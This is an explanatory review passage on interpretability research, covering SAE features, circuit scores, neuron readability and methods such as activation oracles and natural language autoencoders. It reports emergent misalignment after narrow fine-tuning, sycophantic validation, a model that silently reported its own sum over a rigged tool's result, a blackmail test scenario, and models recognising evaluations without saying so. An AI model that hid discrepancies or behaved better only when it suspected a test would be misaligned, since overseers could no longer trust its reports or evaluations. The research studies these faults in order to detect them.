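Without any of these additions, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Subtracting the "misaligned persona" feature, which the technical paper calls "toxic persona", instead of adding it almost eliminated malicious answers from the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective on the model trained on bad legal advice.

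Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including nasty ones. Strengthening a nasty character is one way to make bad car advice more likely, which lowers the loss in fine-tuning, but that character also gives bad answers about everything else. This explanation fits the steering results and the texts that activate the feature, although the team didn't trace the steps in between.

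The change in this one feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main experiments. Nine of the misaligned models had been used in selecting the feature, which weakens this evidence, but the feature also worked for models trained on subtler bad advice. In another test, the feature's activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still gave no misaligned answers. Those appeared once 25% of the health examples, or 75% of the code examples, were bad. A developer monitoring the feature could therefore have noticed a problem before the model gave misaligned answers.

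However, some models fine-tuned on human-written text gave incoherent and misaligned answers even though the misaligned persona feature was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case, because they already knew what the fault was, could provoke it easily, and were comparing two models separated by a short, narrow round of training. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the misaligned persona came 58th out of 2.1 million. That is a high rank, but someone working down the list would have had to read dozens of other features first.

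OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later examined the features that had weakened. The one that weakened most was normally strongest on the token that begins each of the assistant's replies, and restoring it brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. But suppressing the weakened features that were best at restoring good behaviour often did little harm in the original model. OpenAI concludes that the nasty personas drive the misaligned behaviour and the assistant features protect against it.

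### Finding the features behind a particular reply

A developer may not have a fault-free version of a model to compare with the faulty one. Comparing two models can also miss the cause if the features that changed most are not the ones causing the fault. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method that needs only one model, provided that the model sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly on the same prompt.

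The method estimates how much less likely a bad reply would have been without a particular feature. A developer could measure this directly by replacing the feature with its average value and running the model again, but would have to do so separately for each of about 2 million features. The researchers use an estimate instead:

δ = −(*g*·*d*)((*a* − *ā*)·*d*)

- *a* is the activation at a middle layer for one token of the prompt.
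- *ā* is the average activation over a large set of prompts.
- *d* is the direction of the feature.
- *g* is the gradient of the loss on the reply, taken with respect to the numbers in *a* instead of the weights.
- δ is the predicted rise in the loss if the feature were set to its average value.

Suppose *g*·*d* is −0.4, so strengthening the feature would make the bad reply more likely, and (*a* − *ā*)·*d* is 2, so the feature is well above its average. Then δ = −(−0.4 × 2) = 0.8. If the loss is −log of the whole reply's probability, setting the feature to its average would cut that probability to about 45% of its original value (e⁻⁰·⁸).

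One gradient calculation gives *g* for every feature, which is why the method is so much faster. But the formula assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the feature's present value and its average. If it doesn't, the estimate can be badly wrong, so the researchers check the most promising features by steering.

A feature could also score highly because it helps the model write any reply to that prompt. To rule this out, the researchers calculate δ for a good reply to the same prompt and subtract it. The activations on the prompt are the same for both replies, so only the gradients differ. If *g*·*d* is 0.1 for the good reply, δ is −0.2, and the difference is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1. The researchers average these differences over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of replies.

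They tried the method on two faults. The first was emergent misalignment in a model trained on inaccurate health information, which they studied using 35 pairs of replies. The second, studied using 148 pairs, was a model's habit of sometimes validating a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, which resembles the sycophancy that OpenAI had to remove from ChatGPT that April. In both cases, the 100 highest-scoring features included more that could cause or suppress the fault than did the 100 features that differed most between the faulty model and a well-behaved one.

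In both cases, the same feature had the largest effect of any that Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested. Adding it to a well-behaved model raised misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable validation by 40% in the second. The researchers call it the "provocative" feature because steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory text, and because the words most closely associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable".

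The researchers were surprised that two faults as different as bad health advice and excessive agreement shared a feature, and they haven't explained why. GPT-5 described the texts that most activated the feature as long political arguments, so a developer looking for the cause of either fault could easily have passed over it.

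## Do those parts show how the model really works?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as schools teach. The attribution graph instead showed two parallel paths, one that estimated the total and one that worked out its last digit. Claude's explanation was therefore unfaithful, even though it was sensible and the method it described would have given the right answer.

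Researchers can make the same mistake about a model. A feature label or circuit diagram may seem right and fit every example they checked, yet misdescribe the parts that produced the model's output.

### Two scores for a circuit

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two standard scores to test whether a circuit accounts for a behaviour. One of their tasks is to choose the right verb after a phrase such as "The parents". The researchers measure *m*, which is how much higher the model scores "are" than "is", in four conditions:

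- *m*(model): the model runs normally.
- *m*(circuit): the researchers fix every part outside the circuit at its average value.
- *m*(rest): they fix the parts in the circuit at their averages and leave the others alone.
- *m*(none): they fix all the parts at their averages.

The scores are then:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)) ÷ (*m*(model) − *m*(none))

completeness = (*m*(rest) − *m*(none)) ÷ (*m*(model) − *m*(none))

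A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose *m* is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything averaged, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0.2 for the rest of the model. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.05, so the circuit alone reproduces nearly all of the model's result, and little else in the model can replace it.

Researchers need both scores because a model may have two separate groups of parts that can each do the task alone. If either group alone gives an *m* of 4, a researcher who finds only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1. But the completeness score is also 1, because the other group still produces the answer, and this shows that the circuit leaves out parts that can do the task.

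### More than one explanation can fit

Even when a circuit gets perfect scores, researchers still have to interpret what its parts do. One researcher might say that a certain part detects plural subjects, and another that it detects nouns ending in "s". Both descriptions fit "The parents" and "The managers". To tell the two descriptions apart, the researchers would need a sentence about "the children", which is plural but doesn't end in "s". For a more complicated behaviour, they may not know which sentence to try.

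*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks carry out the same mathematical operation. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that their results couldn't be compared because their methods differed. The paper also cites an argument that this may be a basic limit, because several different circuits can match the same behaviour equally well. If so, finding a circuit that matches the behaviour doesn't show that it is the right one.

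SAE features have a similar problem. In the earlier worked example, an SAE rebuilt an activation from a single code feature with a strength of 2, at a penalty of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Two code features with the same direction and a strength of 1 each would rebuild it just as well at the same penalty, 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8. Training does not favor either arrangement, so the number of "code" features in the list is weak evidence of how many the model has.

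### Readable features in an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The standard analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability methods can produce similar false findings. Probes, SAEs and even experiments that change a network's internals can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random.

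Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained SAEs on the trained model, on a copy from before training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same average and spread. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave it a new random list of numbers for each token every time it appeared.

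The researchers then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion weights described each feature and used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the right ones. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, so the test works better there.

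A random network can have readable features because its input already has structure. The word "cat" starts out as the same list of numbers each time, and random layers largely preserve the difference between that list and others. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word, and the label "the word cat" will correctly predict when that feature is active, even though the network hasn't learned anything about cats.

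In the trained model, though, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random versions still responded to only one or a few. So SAEs do find things that a model has learned, but a high average score for the labels doesn't show this. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment was better evidence, because strengthening that feature changed what Claude wrote about itself, and a random network can't write coherent text.

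### Simpler tools often do better

If SAE features are the concepts that a model uses, they should be good for detecting and changing its behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested detection in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). It wanted to recognise prompts with harmful intent in a chat version of Gemma 2, including kinds of prompt that were absent from the training examples. The team compared ordinary linear probes, which read the whole activation, with probes that could read only a few SAE features:

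- The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt.
- A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training examples.
- Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones.
- Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained ordinary probes on the activations that the SAE had rebuilt. These probes did worse on new prompts too, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

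*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts. For detection, a very simple method scored about 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing. It subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, and uses the difference as a direction. SAE features scored about 0.70. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked better than every method that changed its activations, and SAEs were among the weakest of those methods.

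The comparison put SAEs at some disadvantage, because the simple method learned from labelled examples while the researchers chose each SAE feature by its label. Using labelled examples to choose the feature closed much of the gap in detection. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* was a later reply to the comparison.

An SAE also loses part of what the model computes. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an SAE's rebuilt activations replace the real ones at a single layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The damage looks small when measured by loss because large models differ only slightly in loss. Nanda guessed in reply that SAEs could still be useful despite their errors. SAEs have improved since then, but the point about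 measuring damage by loss still holds.

Successful steering is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single direction that produced four different behaviours, including a negative tone, at four different strengths. If the direction stood for one concept, increasing its strength should only have produced more of that concept. He also found two directions that each produced one behaviour, but whose sum produced an unrelated third.

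Hewitt used training to search for directions that would do this, so an SAE's features may be less likely to do it. He expects this objection, and replies that nobody has given a good reason to think SAE features are more natural than his directions. I find it hard to avoid a weaker version of his conclusion, that a developer who has steered with a feature at one strength can't assume it means the same thing at another.

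### What SAEs are still good for

Researchers who still use SAEs have a good reply to most of this, which is that SAEs are useful when nobody knows what to look for. DeepMind's test and *AxBench* both began with a concept that somebody had already chosen. In that situation, a developer can collect labelled examples and train a probe, which takes less compute and usually works better.

The investigations described earlier support this. OpenAI found the "misaligned persona", and Jiang and colleagues found the stock phrase in Tulu 3's training data, by searching through SAE features. A person would have had to think of either one before a probe could find it.

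Faithfulness also matters less for this purpose. If a feature only suggests a hypothesis, researchers can test the hypothesis in other ways, as Jiang and colleagues did by writing new prompts. But SAEs can't show that something is absent. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE had no features for many of the London boroughs that the model could name, so a developer who finds no feature for deception hasn't learned much about whether the model deceives.

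### Were neurons readable all along?

Researchers developed SAEs because they had largely stopped trying to understand models through individual neurons. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". One of its examples was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the leading explanation for neurons like this.

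Nick Cammarata, who worked on InceptionV1 at OpenAI before moving to Goodfire, argued in an October 2026 essay that researchers, himself included, had misread this evidence. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing the car there for later layers to use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

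He also retrained InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When he added standard improvements, developed later, that help deep layers learn, 99 to 100% of them became easy to interpret, with the same network size and amount of training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one kind of car. This counts against the idea that small networks combine unrelated things in one neuron because they run out of neurons, since that should have made the smallest versions the hardest to interpret.

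This is strong evidence about InceptionV1, since only the architecture changed. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more facts. For these, Cammarata relies on early audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90% of them have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

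These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and counts it as one job with offshoots, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two or three. He admits that the figures also change with how many weak activations he includes, and he calls the essay "a working hypothesis".

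### Evidence from other groups

Arora and Wu, who had led the work on *AxBench*, found support for part of this view in November 2025, almost a year before the essay. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, Arora and colleagues found that a circuit of about 200 neurons, out of some 459,000, had almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on the verb task. That was about as small as a circuit made of SAE features, although researchers had generally believed that circuits made of neurons would be much larger.

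Earlier studies had missed this because they looked at the output of the feed-forward part, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. Circuits made from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. Neurons are also exact, whereas an SAE circuit has to include an error term, which nobody can interpret, for whatever the SAE failed to rebuild.

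A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, though, and these sentences were short and built from templates. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons mean by examining both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the running vector. One neuron in the same Llama model responds both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to the John of the New Testament, and it adds "John" in both cases. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

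Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model divided into experts. For each token, they kept the most active 7.8% of neurons in the experts that handled it and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which made the test easier than if they had nearly fit the description.

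In a more demanding test, researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its activations with ones predicted from its description. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9%, but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to 286,000. With 62 layers, the largest model therefore needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for every token. Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs had fewer than 300 active features per token at their one layer, although they captured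 less of the activation.

Goodfire's count also excluded the one expert in its model that handles every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left intact. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. In two other models, neurons looked selective largely because each model had already sorted similar tokens into the same expert.

### Superposition could still be real

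Much of the argument is about whether neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things. That is a different question from whether networks use superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways that neurons could be polysemantic without superposition. For example, every feature might have its own direction, with no overlap, but those directions might not line up with individual neurons.

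In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the running vector but not in the neurons. She reasons that the running vector needs much more compression because it carries information between all the layers, and that overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while SAEs trained on the running vector still solve a real problem.

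Even perfectly readable parts might not make a model readable. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections that exist only because features have to share limited space. Two features that are never active together can have a strong connection that does nothing useful. Someone reading the weights could easily mistake it for part of a mechanism.

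### Ninety percent or 0.01%?

MIT Technology Review asked other researchers about the essay, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their reactions. Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who worked on *AxBench*, said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

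Hilton's figure and the 90% measure different things, so they need not contradict each other. Goodfire counts a neuron as understood when a short description of its functions predicts when it will be active and what it contributes. Hilton's figure is about the model's inner workings as a whole, including how the parts combine to produce behaviour.

The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which make nearly 900 billion pairs. If researchers correctly described every neuron and worked out a million of the connections between them, they would have explained 100% of the neurons but only about 0.0001% of the pairs. This calculation is rough, Hilton may have reached his number in some other way, and most pairs probably don't matter. But a complete list of what the neurons do could still leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained, which seems to be Potts's objection as well.

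### An experiment that would separate the views

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests a simple test of Goodfire's explanations, which is whether they predict a model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. The prompts should be unlike the text that produced the explanations. The suggestions include made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, and attempts to get around safety training.

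Combined with the lessons from random networks, this gives a fairly clear design:

1. Researchers describe a model's neurons and SAE features using ordinary text, and then make no further changes to the descriptions.
2. They collect unusual prompts and ask a second model to predict what the first will do with each one, and how its answer will change if they ablate a particular group of parts.
3. The second model makes these predictions with the prompt alone, with the descriptions of the active neurons, with those of the active SAE features, and with descriptions that the researchers have shuffled so that they belong to the wrong neurons.
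4. The researchers run the prompts, carry out the ablations, and compare the predictions with the results.

The results would strongly support Cammarata's view if the neuron descriptions predicted the model's behavior better than both the prompt alone and the shuffled descriptions, and at least as well as the SAE features. If the SAE features clearly predicted it best, that would suggest that splitting activations into features is worth the effort. Hilton and Potts would seem right if the descriptions correctly predicted which neurons were active but didn't help predict what the model did.

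## Can a model's internal state be translated into plain language?

Even with a correct list of neurons or features, a developer still has to fit together hundreds of labels for every token. Some researchers instead translate the activation directly into words. The simplest method produces a few single words, and the most recent produces several sentences.

### Words that the model is close to saying

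The logit lens takes the rescaling and scoring steps that normally follow the last layer and applies them to an activation from an earlier one, as if the layers in between didn't exist:

scores = *W* norm(*h*)

Here *h* is the activation, norm is the rescaling step, and *W* is the table of weights that scores every token in the vocabulary. The developer then reads the tokens with the highest scores. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses the top 30. The method needs no training, because norm and *W* are already part of the model.

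The logit lens can give the wrong word for earlier layers, because they may store information in a different form from the last one. Suppose the running vector has two numbers, and the table uses the first as the score for "basketball" and the second as the score for "piano". If a middle layer stores basketball in the second number and later layers move it to the first, then (0, 2) means basketball in the middle layer, but the logit lens would output "piano".

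Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to correct for this. Researchers calculate how a small change in each number of the activation would change each number of the final vector, both at the same token and at later ones. They average the results over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives one table, *J*, for each layer:

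*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

scores = *W* norm(*Jh*)

Here *h*′ is the final vector. In the example, *J* would swap the two numbers, so (0, 2) would become (2, 0) and the lens would output "basketball". Averaging across prompts matters because a calculation on a single prompt would mix an activation's general meaning with how the model uses it in that prompt.

Including later tokens also matters, since versions of the lens that ignored them scored only slightly better than the logit lens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, gives the example of a model reading the name Michael Jordan. The model retrieves facts about him before it is clear which ones it will need. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well come up later.

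The Jacobian lens can show words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readings included "halfway" and "done". When the model read search results containing a prompt injection (text planted to give the model instructions), the readings showed that it had recognised the attack. But the lens can only show concepts that have a single token, and the readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. In the October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings.

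The lens takes little compute to set up, and the reviewer's team got it working on a Qwen model with 27 billion weights by averaging over just 25 prompts. The reviewer considers it clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses, but less useful for confirming them. A reader of the review then tested it on a model that followed hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, where guessing would score 0.5, and a method that only counted words scored 0.690. The difference was too small to meet the standard the reader had set in advance.

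### Asking questions about an activation

With an activation oracle, a developer can ask one model questions about another model's activations, such as whether a piece of text is positive in tone or what the assistant's instructions are, without showing it the text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They write a prompt that contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and then add one recorded activation, *v*, to the running vector at each placeholder:

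*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

This scales the activation to the same length as the vector *h* that is already there, so the oracle can take activations from different layers. The team trained its oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the hidden instructions that an assistant was following
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
- requests to predict the words just before or after the activations

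Training an oracle took 10 chip-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion. Either would cost less than $300 at Denain and Wu's prices. The oracles did well at finding secrets that researchers had planted in models.

Activation oracles are less dependable on other questions. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle could barely predict whether a model was about to answer A or B, even from the tokens immediately before the answer. It scored 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it made them up.

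Relying on questions limits how useful an oracle is. If a developer asks whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer from the question alone, without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes of wording shifted their own oracles' scores by up to 10%. The developer also has to know what to ask.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

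A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither a question nor examples with known answers. Its two models, the verbalizer that writes the description and the reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from it, both start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them as follows:

1. They run the original model on a large collection of text and record activations from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. They scale every activation to a length of 1.
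2. They give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and put the activation where one of the prompt's tokens would normally go. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description, and a final calculation turns its last activation into a guess at the original.
4. Before the two models train together, they learn from readable summaries. The researchers have Claude Opus 4.5 read a text up to a certain token and summarise what a language model would need in order to predict the next one. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
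5. The two models then train together without any more summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the verbalizer's latest descriptions.

In step 5 both models are trying to lower the same loss, averaged over many activations:

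loss = ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description, and AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's estimate of *h*. A further penalty discourages descriptions that stray too far from the style of the original summaries.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average loss) ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

The second average is the error from always guessing the mean activation, *h̄*. If that error is 0.5 and the NLA's loss is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect NLA would score 1. Training on the summaries typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. So even after joint training, an NLA fails to recover 20 to 40% of the variation, and the score doesn't show whether the missing part matters.

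The summaries may also have a lasting influence. Claude wrote them without access to the activations, so it was guessing at another model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions for this step steer Claude toward particular answers and introduce unknown biases.

### English prompts answered in Russian

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate why early versions answered some English prompts in other languages. In one case, the user wrote about a personal crisis and mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian.

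The word "vodka" probably didn't cause the model to answer in Russian, though it looked like the obvious cause. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They also examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

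The model seemed to be checking for signs that the user's first language was not English. The researchers guessed that it had learned this from faulty SFT data, in which somebody had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. To predict those answers, a model would have to infer the original language from small clues in the English. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

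This is a strong case for the method, because the NLA's output pointed to something specific that the researchers could check without it. They probably wouldn't have known what to ask an activation oracle, since nothing in the prompt suggested that the user was Russian. The published account doesn't include a retraining run without the faulty examples, so the evidence that those examples caused the behaviour is good but incomplete.

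### A tool that returned the wrong number

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had given a different number, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the problem and later drew on that answer instead of the tool's. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. The researchers therefore think that the model noticed the mismatch as it wrote, and had not planned to deceive the user.

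They used an attribution graph to check the account of where 491 came from. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the original problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the answer, but the first had more effect. This supports the account, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model meant to deceive anyone. That interpretation still depends mostly on when the word "deception" appeared in the descriptions.

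### Editing a description to change the behaviour

Researchers can also test a description by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and the NLA descriptions at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at that point.

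When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house" instead. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as a line about "a mouse in a house of a cat". This may be because the plan has more effect at another layer. Replacing the whole activation did nothing in Opus 4.6, but in the older Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA had been trained on the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

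The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the steering could simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem because its edit mentioned no particular number. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. The behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

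In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the activation affects the model's choice but question whether it represents a belief about rewards. Adding the difference might work much like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised, which would also change its answer.

### Does the model recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Some models say that they suspect a test. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 sometimes chose not to blackmail the engineer and mentioned no suspicion, but the NLA descriptions of its internal state included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

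Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens by sampling 50 tokens from each transcript and counting the transcript if it had at least one telling description. A language model judged the descriptions, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they had marked by hand.

The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never openly mentioned a test. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using Claude Code, the method flagged 2, both about designing evaluations. Anthropic reports a figure of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

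Nobody can look up what the model believed, so the researchers tried changing that belief. They made a steering direction by subtracting the activations on a neutral prompt from those on a prompt that told the model it was in a test. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose when they added this direction and fell when they subtracted it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences could be due to chance.

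These results show that the measure responds to something related to testing. But the 16% figure depends on how many tokens the researchers sample, so it doesn't estimate how often the model believes it is in a test. If each description independently had a 0.35% chance of showing awareness, 50 descriptions per transcript would flag 16% of transcripts and 200 would flag 50%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

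Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic objection, that the descriptions might reflect a prompt's artificial feel or a benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested. Both would be stronger in tests and weaker when someone makes the prompt more realistic. Some descriptions name a benchmark, which suggests that the model recognised more than an odd style, but recognising a well-known benchmark question is different from suspecting that the prompt is set up to trick it.

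A developer could also ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question might prompt the model to put together clues it had not considered while answering. The developer would also have to trust the model to answer honestly.

### Other ways to measure evaluation awareness

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used a linear direction instead of an NLA. The direction came from comparing activations on short prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". It separated real conversations from test questions in all six open models tested, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. Olmo 3 already had some of this ability after pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning strengthened it.

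The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The direction also did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was weaker than the strongest correlation from a random direction.

This could mean that models often recognise a test without mentioning it, or that the direction responds to how a prompt looks. The real conversations came from a collection of ChatGPT logs and the test questions from published benchmarks, so the two sets differed in many ways besides whether they were tests. Steering somewhat supports the first explanation, because pushing a model towards the "evaluator" end of the direction made it mention tests more often.

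Anthropic's researchers found similar signs with the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" appear in the lens's readings from safety tests, and that ablating the corresponding patterns sometimes led to bad behaviour the model had not shown before. The reviewer finds the words persuasive but is more cautious about the ablation, because it may only stop the model from writing that a scenario is fake, which could change what it does next.

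### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. In the rhyme example, one description included a quotation about wearing a white jacket that was nowhere in the prompt. For a text about Korean history, the NLA's output included a historical source that the text didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were more often right than names or quotations, and true statements were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for recurring themes rather than relying on single statements.

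A developer can check such details against the text. It's much harder to check a statement about what the model was thinking, and training on reconstruction doesn't ensure that it is true. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two parts. One is that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part, in which case the second could be missing or false without changing the score.

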